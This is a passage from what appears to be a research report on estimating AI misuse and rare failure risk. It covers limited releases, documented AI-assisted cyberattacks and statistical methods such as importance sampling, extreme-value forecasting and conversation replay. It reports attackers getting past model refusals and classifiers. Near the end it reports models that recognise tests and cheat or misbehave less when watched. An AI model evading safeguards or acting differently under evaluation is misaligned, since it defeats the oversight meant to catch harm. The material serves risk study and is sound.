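A malicious user with access still has to try, get help that makes a material difference, and succeed. Let u be the chance that such a user tries during the release, h the chance that someone who tries gets material help, and c the chance that someone with that help succeeds. The chance that the cohort produces the harm is then

1 − (1 − q × u × h × c)ⁿ

Suppose u is 50%, h is 20% and c is 10%, so that their product is 1%. The vetted cohort of 10,000 has about a 0.01% chance of producing the harm, and the unvetted cohort has a 1% chance. One billion users would produce about ten harms a month.

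A simpler method is to multiply the chance that the cohort includes a malicious user by u, h and c. This gives the same answer for the vetted cohort, but 0.63% instead of 1% for the unvetted one, because it ignores the possibility of two or more malicious users.

Some attackers would have succeeded without the AI system, and their attacks belong to the background rate. To measure what the system adds, the developer should set c to the increase it causes in the chance of success. If each of the four inputs could be three times too high or too low, the result could still be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction.

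### Harm to people outside the cohort

The expected damage from misuse is the expected number of successful attacks multiplied by D, the average damage per success. Cutting a release from one billion users to 10,000 reduces the number of attackers with access but leaves D unchanged. A user who breaks into a hospital's computers harms its patients whether or not they have used the AI system.

Biology is the extreme case. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of automated research, notes that such laboratories use small quantities of chemicals, which limits the scale of most accidents. Small quantities do not limit the scale of accidents with organisms, because organisms can reproduce after they escape. A Geneva Paper on pandemics from GCSP (2022), a Swiss centre for security policy, warned that one person with the right knowledge could start several pandemics at once.

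The average damage may also be a poor summary. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites research suggesting that deaths from biological and chemical terrorism follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. If this pattern held and no attack could kill more than one million people, half of all attacks would kill four people or fewer, but the average would be about 2,000 deaths. A developer who estimated D from a handful of past attacks would probably see only small ones and set D far too low. The estimate of 2,000 is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumed maximum and on extending the pattern well beyond most of the recorded attacks.

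### Documented attacks by one person or group

Computer crime provides better evidence, because several AI-assisted attacks have become public since mid-2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, described criminals using AI coding agents to extort money over stolen data. One hacker attacked at least 17 organisations, including health-care and emergency services, and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025).

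Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reported that suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) notes that only Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign, and that some independent researchers disputed the report because it included no technical traces they could check.

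Outsiders discovered two of the next cases. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that used AI models from at least two companies to break into network security devices in more than 55 countries within six weeks. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans and victim data on a publicly accessible server.

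The security company Gambit found records of a larger theft in a similar way. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit came across publicly available conversations between the attacker and Claude. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied being a victim. Check Point Research attributes the theft to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) attributes it to a small group.

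| Attack | Attackers | Targets or victims | Who noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, mid-2025 | One hacker | At least 17 organisations | Anthropic, which reported the case |
| Espionage, reported November 2025 | One suspected state-sponsored group | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | Anthropic, through its own monitoring |
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | One person or a small group | Nine agencies | Gambit, from conversations in public view |
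| Network devices, January to February 2026 | One person or a small group | Over 600 devices | Amazon, from files the attacker left exposed |
| European politics, spring 2026 | One activist | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | Anthropic, in its own investigation |

The activist in the last row targeted political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and built a website where anyone could look up people connected with a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic had never approved this user, and the activist's traffic was mixed with the customers' own.

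In the Mexican case, Gambit counted 195 million taxpayer records among the stolen data. That exceeds the country's population, so the count probably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died. Even so, if the attacker had been the only malicious user in a cohort of 10,000, the theft would have exposed 19,500 records per user in the cohort. An attacker can also reach many victims through a single supplier. Anthropic describes a criminal who broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

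It is harder to establish how much the AI systems contributed. AWS judged that the attacker it described had low to medium skill and worked on a scale that would once have required a larger, more skilled team. Yet the attacker got in through weak passwords and exposed connections, and moved on when a target was well defended. According to Anthropic, none of the computer attacks in its 2026 report depended on a wholly new technique, and in several of the most serious ones a person directed every step. AI mainly supplied labour, which let one person attack many targets at once.

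These cases show that a single user can harm many organisations, but they cannot be used to estimate q. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, and nobody knows how many attackers failed or escaped notice. Amazon and Gambit found their cases because the attackers were careless with their own files, so more careful attackers would be missing from the table.

### Which attackers could succeed

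Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a similar chain for biological attacks. An actor has to pass N steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power (roughly, skill and resources). Power is distributed across actors according to a power law, so weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing all of them is the product of the chances of passing each one.

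A simplified version shows how the number of steps matters. Suppose one million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, and 100 strong actors each have a 90% chance. The table gives the expected number of successes if all of them tried.

| Steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 | 2% |
| 5 | 10 | 59 | 14% |
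| 4 | 100 | 66 | 60% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 | 93% |

When an attack requires many steps, the likely perpetrator is a strong actor, as Sandberg and Nelson found in their full model. As the number of steps falls, weak actors become the more likely perpetrators. An AI system that reliably got its users through two of six steps would multiply weak actors' successes by 100 and strong actors' by only 1.2. The share of capable malicious users, q, therefore depends on the system as well as its users. A developer cannot reuse last year's estimate of q if the new model turns previously harmless people into capable attackers.

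Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly determines who can succeed. If a weak actor has a one in a million chance of passing one step, perfect help with all the others cannot raise the overall chance above one in a million.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that global biological catastrophes involve such a step. How a new organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, so neither its maker nor an AI system could predict it from the design alone. Montague estimates that the testing needed to find out is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and concludes that only malicious actors with large resources could complete it. If so, governments should rely more on intelligence work to find large, secret programmes than on controlling many individuals'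 access.

If Montague is right, a lone amateur in a small cohort could not cause a harm of that kind. But the estimate of difficulty comes from reasoning, because there are no data on such attempts. It also applies only to new organisms that spread widely, not to smaller attacks that are still severe. And an attacker may not have to complete the hardest step alone. GCSP warned that once researchers identify a virus as capable of causing a pandemic, more than 1,000 people could make it. The disagreement is largely about whether someone else's published work can replace the testing.

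Independence is probably the weakest assumption when modeling AI misuse as a chain of steps, as it is for combined safeguards. If one method of evading an AI system's refusals works for every step, an attacker who gets help with the first step will also get help with the rest.

### Estimating the risk that an AI system adds

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could turn tests of its safeguards into an estimate of risk. They consider novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The yearly risk is

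R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage per success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates R with the AI system and without it, and the difference is the risk that the system adds.

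In this model, safeguards protect people by slowing attackers down. The developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. If 30 days of useful work require 60 more days of evading safeguards, an attacker who spends 90 days is only as likely to succeed as one who spends 30 days with an unprotected system.

For example, suppose novices make ten attempts a year and spend 90 days on each. Each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with an unprotected system, so the expected number of successes a year is 0.03 without AI and 0.3 with the system. If safeguards waste 60 of the 90 days, and the chance of success after 30 unhindered days is 1%, the expected number with the protected system is 0.1 a year, which is 0.07 more than without AI. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the protected system adds $70 million a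 year in expected damage.

The formula has no term for the size of the cohort, but a developer could multiply the added risk by the share of attackers who have access. That share can differ greatly from the share of the public who have access. A cohort of 10,000 is one in 100,000 of a billion potential users, but if attackers are 100 times over-represented in the cohort, it contains about one in 1,000 of them. The system would then add 0.00007 successful attacks a year instead of 0.07, and each would still do $1 billion of damage.

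Clymer and colleagues state that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. Three fit the recent computer attacks badly:

- An attack may need much less than two weeks. Gambit found that the Mexican attacker took only 40 minutes to overcome Claude's refusals, according to Live Science, and Anthropic describes a breach that went from first access to mass theft within hours.
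- The number of attempts a year may not be fixed. Anthropic expects cheaper, automated attacks to make more targets worth attacking, so releasing a system could increase a as well as p(t).
- Attempts may not be independent. The group that attacked 30 AI companies found one method that worked and repeated it against all of them.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model is meant for slow routes to large-scale harm, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem. They also assume that a developer can correct a dangerous release within a month. That was soon enough in a simulation with example values, where a method that defeated all safeguards took three months to push the risk over the chosen limit, but it would be far too late for an attack that takes days.

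### What a clean record among vetted users can show

Vetting lowers the risk of misuse during a limited release, but it does so by excluding attackers, whose behaviour the developer needs to learn about. Even if every capable malicious user would succeed if given access, the vetted cohort of 10,000 would still have a 99% chance of a month without harm, because it probably includes no such user. A month without harm would therefore do little to show whether attackers could exploit the system.

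Let x be the chance that a malicious user with access causes the harm, which is u × h × c. The expected number of malicious users is n × q, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on x after a release with no harm is 3/(nq). If that is above 100%, the bound doesn't rule out any value of x.

| One-month release | Expected malicious users | Chance of no harm if all of them would succeed | Upper bound on x if no harm occurs |
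|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 vetted applicants | 0.01 | 99% | No bound |
| 10,000 unvetted applicants | 1 | 37% | No bound |
| 100,000 unvetted applicants | 10 | under 0.01% | 30% |
| One billion members of the public | 1,000 | effectively zero | 0.3% |

To show that x is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 malicious users, which means admitting three million unvetted applicants. Such a trial would expose the public to the risk it was supposed to measure. These figures assume that the developer knows q and notices every successful attack.

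Patient attackers weaken the evidence further. Someone who plans a serious crime may behave well while the developer is watching a small group closely, then act after full release. Then u is lower during the trial than afterward, so even a cohort with many malicious users could produce a clean record.

A small cohort is also a weak test of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues note that a larger pool of users may discover and share ways around them, and that the people who do so need not intend harm. If one user in 100,000 finds and publishes such a method each month, a cohort of 10,000 has a 9.5% chance of producing one in a given month, while a billion users would produce about 10,000. Where vetted users face fewer refusals than the public, as in OpenAI's programme for security work, their use does not test the safeguards that apply to the public.

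Anthropic's 2026 report contains a record of this kind. Its cases came from the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards, or of models in the class of Claude Mythos, which it first gave only to selected organisations. The absence of cases alone doesn't show whether the safeguards worked, few attackers had access, or Anthropic missed some misuse.

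Vetting can also admit the wrong people. In CTC Sentinel (2022), a journal on terrorism, Audrey Kurth Cronin argued that the most important new biological risks come largely from knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives, agents of hostile states and careless experimenters. Many of them would have real qualifications and a plausible purpose. Anthropic's 2026 biological cases involved working scientists whose research could serve either medicine or weapons, and the company does not claim that they meant harm. Checking their identity and employer would have done little to show which use they intended. If vetting stops 99% of amateurs but only half of expert insiders, the few attackers who get through will be the ones most likely to succeed.

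### The case for starting with a small, vetted cohort

A developer can watch a small cohort much more closely than the public. If each user has 100 conversations a month, a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and staff spend three minutes reading each false alert, the reading takes about 50 hours a month for 10,000 users and five million hours for one billion. In the small cohort, staff could also examine a user's whole history, which matters because attackers often divide a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. In the Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions.

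Close observation can reveal attempts as well as completed harms. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. The investigation that followed uncovered a service that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models. If staff catch attempts early, a release can provide evidence about u and h even if c is zero.

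Such observation requires access to the conversations, but the same service sent its requests through an arrangement under which Anthropic did not retain their content. Companies in a vetted cohort may ask for similar confidentiality, and each one that gets it reduces what the developer can see. Attackers can also be hard to remove. After Anthropic banned the service's accounts, its operator was back within days. Vetted access has an advantage here, because a new verified identity should take longer to obtain than a new free account.

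The other main benefit of a limited release is that it gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before most attackers have the same system. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this preparation lowers either an attack's chance of success or the damage a successful attack causes. If it halved the chance of success, the reduction in harm after full release to one billion users would be the same as from removing 500 of the 1,000 malicious users. The vetted cohort would have exposed the public to an expected 0.01 malicious users, so one month's benefit would be 50,000 times the misuse risk from the limited release. Even if preparation cut the chance of success by only 1%, the benefit would be 1,000 times that risk.

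This argument depends on defenders using the extra time and on attackers being unable to get similar help elsewhere. It doesn't depend on learning anything from the vetted users' clean record. Restrictions on a strong model can force people onto a weaker one. Anthropic's classifiers blocked a bird flu researcher's requests on its better models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of its weakest, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. But attackers can also switch to another company's model. The operator of the covert service programmed it to send biology requests to another company's more permissive model, and the Mexican attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, while Gambit reported that ChatGPT had supplied useful advice. If a rival's public model offers the same help, restricting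 the first model gives defenders little extra time.

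## Estimating rare failure rates without waiting for harm

A developer can run an AI system millions of times before giving anyone outside the company access to it. In a sealed test environment, no user loses files when the system deletes something by mistake, so testing can add evidence that a small cohort cannot, and the results can inform the prior used when deciding whether to enlarge a release. Random testing still needs as many trials as a release does, about three million for a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. Several methods provide more information from fewer tests, but each replaces the missing data with an assumption.

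### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing dangerous inputs more often than they occur in real use, then weighting each result to correct for this. Let p(x) be the share of real use that consists of input x, and q(x) its share of the tests. Let h(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate in real use is

Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the tests, with each failure weighted by p(x)/q(x). To estimate it, the developer runs n tests, adds up the weights of those that failed and divides by n.

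Suppose an AI agent works on users' computers and sometimes deletes the wrong files. In past records, one task in 1,000 is a clean-up with clear instructions and one in 10,000 is a clean-up with vague instructions. The developer runs 10,000 tests and devotes 80% of them to clean-ups.

| Kind of task | Share of real use | Tests | Weight per failure | Failures | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
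| Clean-up, vague instructions | 0.01% | 4,000 | 0.00025 | 40 | 0.01 |
| Clean-up, clear instructions | 0.1% | 4,000 | 0.0025 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Everything else | 99.89% | 2,000 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted failures add up to 0.02, and dividing by the 10,000 tests gives a failure rate of two in a million tasks. The margin of error from chance is about one in a million either way. If the developer had chosen tasks at random, 10,000 tests would have had only a 2% chance of producing any failure, and the same precision would have required about seven million tests.

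The last row of the table is a weak point. By the rule of three, 2,000 tests without a failure only show that the failure rate on other tasks is below 1.5 in 1,000. Because those tasks make up nearly all real use, the overall rate could be as high as 1,500 in a million. The estimate of two in a million is sound only if the developer has another reason to believe that the agent almost never deletes the wrong files during other work. The estimate also depends on the weights. If vague clean-ups are three times as common as the records suggest, the overall rate doubles to four in a million.

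The estimate can be far too low if the tests leave out a dangerous kind of input. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves a folder linked to a shared drive, and the agent wipes the shared copy in 10% of these tasks. The true failure rate is 12 in a million. If the testers never thought of linked folders, their estimate stays at two in a million, with the same narrow margin of error, however many tests they run.

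Including a few tests with a linked folder barely helps. If one test in 100,000 involves a linked folder, each failure in those tests has a weight of 10. A run of 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of finding no such failure, which gives an estimate near two in a million, and a 1% chance of finding one, which raises the estimate to about 1,000 in a million. These estimates average out to the correct rate, but almost every one is badly wrong.

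*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal requirement that every outcome possible in real use must have some chance of occurring in the tests. Developers can't rely on the usual diagnostics to reveal a violation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard check, which measures how unevenly the weights are spread, can give a good result even when the tests have missed an important way for the event to occur.

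### Finding rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early study of this problem in language models. Wu and Hilton fed random text of various kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, to three very small models and estimated how often each would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They picked tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

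Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the target token more likely. Two others, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, fitted a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and estimated how often those numbers would reach the range that produces the token. One of these split each internal state into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Recombining them is valid only if the two parts are independent.

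Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, but it requires finding at least one input that triggers the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be impossible to reverse. No feasible search would find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. A harmful behaviour with a secret trigger could also be this hard to find by searching.

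Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, address the resulting estimates of zero with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if a score must pass six levels, and has a one in ten chance of passing each level once it has passed the previous ones, the final probability is one in a million. When they treated overestimates and underestimates as about equally bad, multilevel splitting beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better, because it tends to overestimate. For a severe harm, a developer may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

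Single tokens are very different from real harms, and Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for the same input. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model almost always refuses may occasionally succeed. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

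To measure such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gave harmful answers more often. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the unsafe version. This method matched the results of random sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000.

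An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, so its false alarms limit how low a rate the method can measure. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could greatly alter the rate. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a paraphrase raised the estimated rate for the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

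Yang and colleagues have since estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them more often. Random sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient, even counting the retraining. But most of the events were appearances of particular tokens, chosen because their true rates could be checked, and the larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million could still be wrong by a factor of about 16.

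### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Even a perfect estimate for each test query would leave out the queries that the developer did not test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums such as record floods, to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be in a set much larger than the test set.

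The first step is to find a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers the query once. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will usually look harmless, but the developer can measure the probability by sampling many answers or calculate it from the model's word probabilities.

Let p be an elicitation probability and let ψ = −ln(−ln p), which stretches out the differences between small probabilities. For the highest values, extreme-value theory suggests a straight-line relationship between ψ and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Jones and colleagues fit the line

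ln(1/n) = aψ + b

to the ten highest values in the test set, where 1/n is the share of queries at or above ψ. They then extend the line to larger n to forecast the highest value among n queries. Solving for p shows that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability to expect is one in a million (10^-6) among 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10^-4) among 1,000 queries. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its value. If it keeps falling to two-thirds of its value with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 among 10,000 queries and 1.78 among 100,000.

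| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Small errors in the measured values can greatly change the forecast. If the second value were one in 30,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from one in 60 to about one in 310.

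Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast simulated releases of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For the chance of at least one harmful answer, they forecast releases of up to 500,000. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword instead of harmful answers in general. The table gives their average logarithmic errors as factors and compares the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the ψ values.

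| Quantity forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 320 times |

A minority of very poor forecasts raised the first average. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions, the typical error was a factor of 1.5.

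These releases were at most a few thousand times larger than the test sets. A service with a billion users could receive a billion queries in a day, a million times as many as the largest test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but nobody has checked. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. If the most dangerous real queries are in a language that the test set lacks, the ten highest test values contain no information about them. The assumption also fails if attackers change their queries in response to the model.

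Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities for harmful answers in general. Their forecasts were accurate but extrapolated much less far, from 30% of a set of paraphrased requests to the other 70%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method outside language models and notes an advantage over importance sampling, which deliberately causes many failures during testing. That may be dangerous if the failures are severe and the test environment is not fully sealed.

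### Replaying past conversations

Test queries written by researchers may not resemble what users ask. Developers can instead take real conversations with an existing model, remove its last reply and have the new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. AI graders count the bad replies, and the share of replies that are bad is the forecast of the new model's failure rate. After release, the same graders check a sample of real conversations, so the company can measure how accurate the forecast was.

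The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at how the model behaved after release. The table shows six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
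| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for any of the 20 kinds would have been a factor of about 2.5.

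Replay is most useful for detecting large changes. Across three model changes, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, predicted it correctly for seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change did about as well as replay overall. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 rates, but its average score was no better.

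All 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred at least twice per 100,000 replies, so this record provides little evidence about harms that occur once in a million replies or less. Replay is also limited by sample size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million has a 9.5% chance of including. They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and weighting the results to correct for this, which would be importance sampling with real conversations as the inputs.

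Replaying a larger sample of old conversations would not help with new uses. If the new model is the first that can manage a user's bank account, the old conversations contain no requests to do so, and replaying them would not reveal how often the model sends money to the wrong person. Replay also misses how users respond to the new model, since it generates only one reply. The study excluded business customers' conversations and conversations with file attachments, so its rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

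Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the responses of these tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a model shown a real and an imitated session and asked to pick the real one chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the imitation is realistic in ordinary sessions, but weaker evidence about rare failures, which may depend on details that the imitator gets wrong.

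Outsiders can replay public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Precursor events

A precursor event is a more frequent, less harmful event that can lead to the severe harm. For example, an agent might try to delete a company's database without permission, only for a confirmation screen to stop it. If every case of the severe harm begins with the precursor, then

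severe harm rate = r × c

where r is the rate of the precursor and c is the chance that a precursor leads to the severe harm. Upper bounds on r and c multiply to give an upper bound on the harm rate.

Counting precursors helps only if the developer can estimate c, the probability that a precursor leads to harm, from other evidence. Suppose a cohort of 10,000 users produces 40 attempted deletions in a month, and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound on r, the rate of attempts, is 52 in 10,000, and the 95% upper bound on c is 7.2%. Their product is 3.8 in 10,000, which is higher than the bound of 3 in 10,000 from ignoring the attempts and applying the rule of three to successful deletions.

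Suppose the developer also stages 3,000 attempted deletions in a copy of the real environment, and the confirmation screen stops them all. The upper bound on c falls to one in 1,000 and the upper bound on the harm rate falls to 5.2 in a million, almost 60 times lower than the bound from the release alone. The new bound on the harm rate is the product of two 95% bounds, so it holds with at least 90% confidence. It also depends on whether the staged attempts resemble real ones. The calculation does not cover an agent that finds a way around the confirmation screen.

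For many harms, a developer can't measure c by deliberately causing the precursor. It can count replies that handle suicidal thoughts badly, but it can't ethically expose people at risk to such replies to learn how often one leads to a death. Without that measurement, the only certain upper bound on c is 100%, so the upper bound on the rate of the severe harm is no lower than the upper bound on the rate of the precursor.

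Workplace safety managers have long filled this gap with a fixed ratio. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who had studied insurance records of industrial accidents, proposed that each major injury came with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce severe ones in proportion. Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check the figures. He was also comparing similar accidents, so there is little reason to expect that preventing slips on a wet floor will prevent explosions.

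Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Taubitz, a safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, and his colleagues noticed that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. When they told senior managers, the managers' belief in Heinrich's ratio, which became known as the triangle, was a "huge barrier". Others defend a weaker version of the idea. *The “Safety Triangle”* (2018) is an interview about a US government study of mines, which tested whether near misses and lesser injuries affect the number of later deaths and found the triangle useful but complicated. Minor events can therefore be a warning even if there is no constant ratio that a developer could use for c.

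AI developers have found warning signs of this kind. OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This helps reviewers decide where to look, but they cannot use it to bound the failure rate. If 10% of conversations showed a worsening mood, 82% of the violations would still occur in the other conversations. Fixing a precursor can also change c. If a developer trains an agent not to make clumsy attempts to delete things, the attempts that remain may be the ones most likely to succeed.

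### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but many recent models can distinguish the two. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from tests, it classified as tests 99% to 100% of records from conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations. The similar rates for real and replayed conversations are a strong argument for replay.

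Recognition biases an estimate only if it changes behaviour. Suppose the model recognises a share a of the tests and fails k times as often in those as it otherwise would. If its true failure rate is p, the tests will show an average rate of

p × (1 − a + a × k)

If the model recognises every test and fails one-fifth as often in tests as in real use, the true failure rate is five times the measured one. If it recognises 99% of tests and never fails in those, the true rate is 100 times the measured one. This has the same effect as a loss of detection sensitivity, so the upper bound after n tests without failure is 3/n multiplied by the same factor, 5 in the first case and 100 in the second. Running more tests of the same kind does not correct the bias.

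Some evidence from November 2026 suggests that k can be small. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the tester added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. A tester who saw only the 7% figure for Fable 5.2 would underestimate its rate of cheating by a factor of about five. The result comes from one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar effect in a different setting, where telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in their answers.

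Safety tests can also overstate failure rates. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one.

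The model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described it as a test of its boundaries. Some developers try to suppress test recognition by altering a model's internal activity. Zhuang and Aranguri warn that this could lower the overall rate of recognition without changing the part that affects safety.

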